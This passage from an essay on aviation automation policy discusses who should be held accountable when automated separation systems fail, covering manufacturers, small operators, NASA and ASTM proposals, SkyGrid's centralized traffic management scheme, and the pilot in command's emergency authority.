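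Manufacturers would have to define the limits of their systems and make the systems' decisions transparent enough for the user to oversee. That is a real duty, but it does more to separate their responsibility from the user's than to divide the blame equally. The NASA and ASTM papers do not independently support each other, since Lacher and Dietrich worked on both. Some of the ASTM contributors came from companies that develop highly automated aircraft, which have an interest in who pays for mistakes.

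A large airline can demand test results from a manufacturer and employ engineers to study them, but a charter company with three aircraft probably can't. Making the small company accountable could put it in the same position as the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for failures it had little control over. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to publish the limits of their systems, so that small companies would not have to negotiate for that information.

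The regulator would also need to measure a system's performance both around aircraft that share their plans and around those that don't. NASA's scheme would have participating aircraft share theirs, which would supply the intentions that TCAS II lacks, but other aircraft would still use the same airspace. A system might keep its distance very reliably from aircraft whose plans it had and do much worse with a helicopter like the one over the Potomac.

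SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) instead assumes that an automated traffic management system is the primary means of separating aircraft. A central system could have information about every flight, and its provider would be an obvious party to hold accountable. But a single error could affect many aircraft at once. SkyGrid, a joint venture of Boeing, also acknowledges that this arrangement may need a new class of airspace.

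Neither a company nor a central system can easily take over the captain's power to break the rules in an emergency. Blanks and colleagues point out that American regulations give that power to the pilot in command, not the company. They ask whether a company could specify such deviations in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. This would work for emergencies the company had foreseen, such as an engine failure over a city, but the captain has the power because some emergencies are unforeseen.
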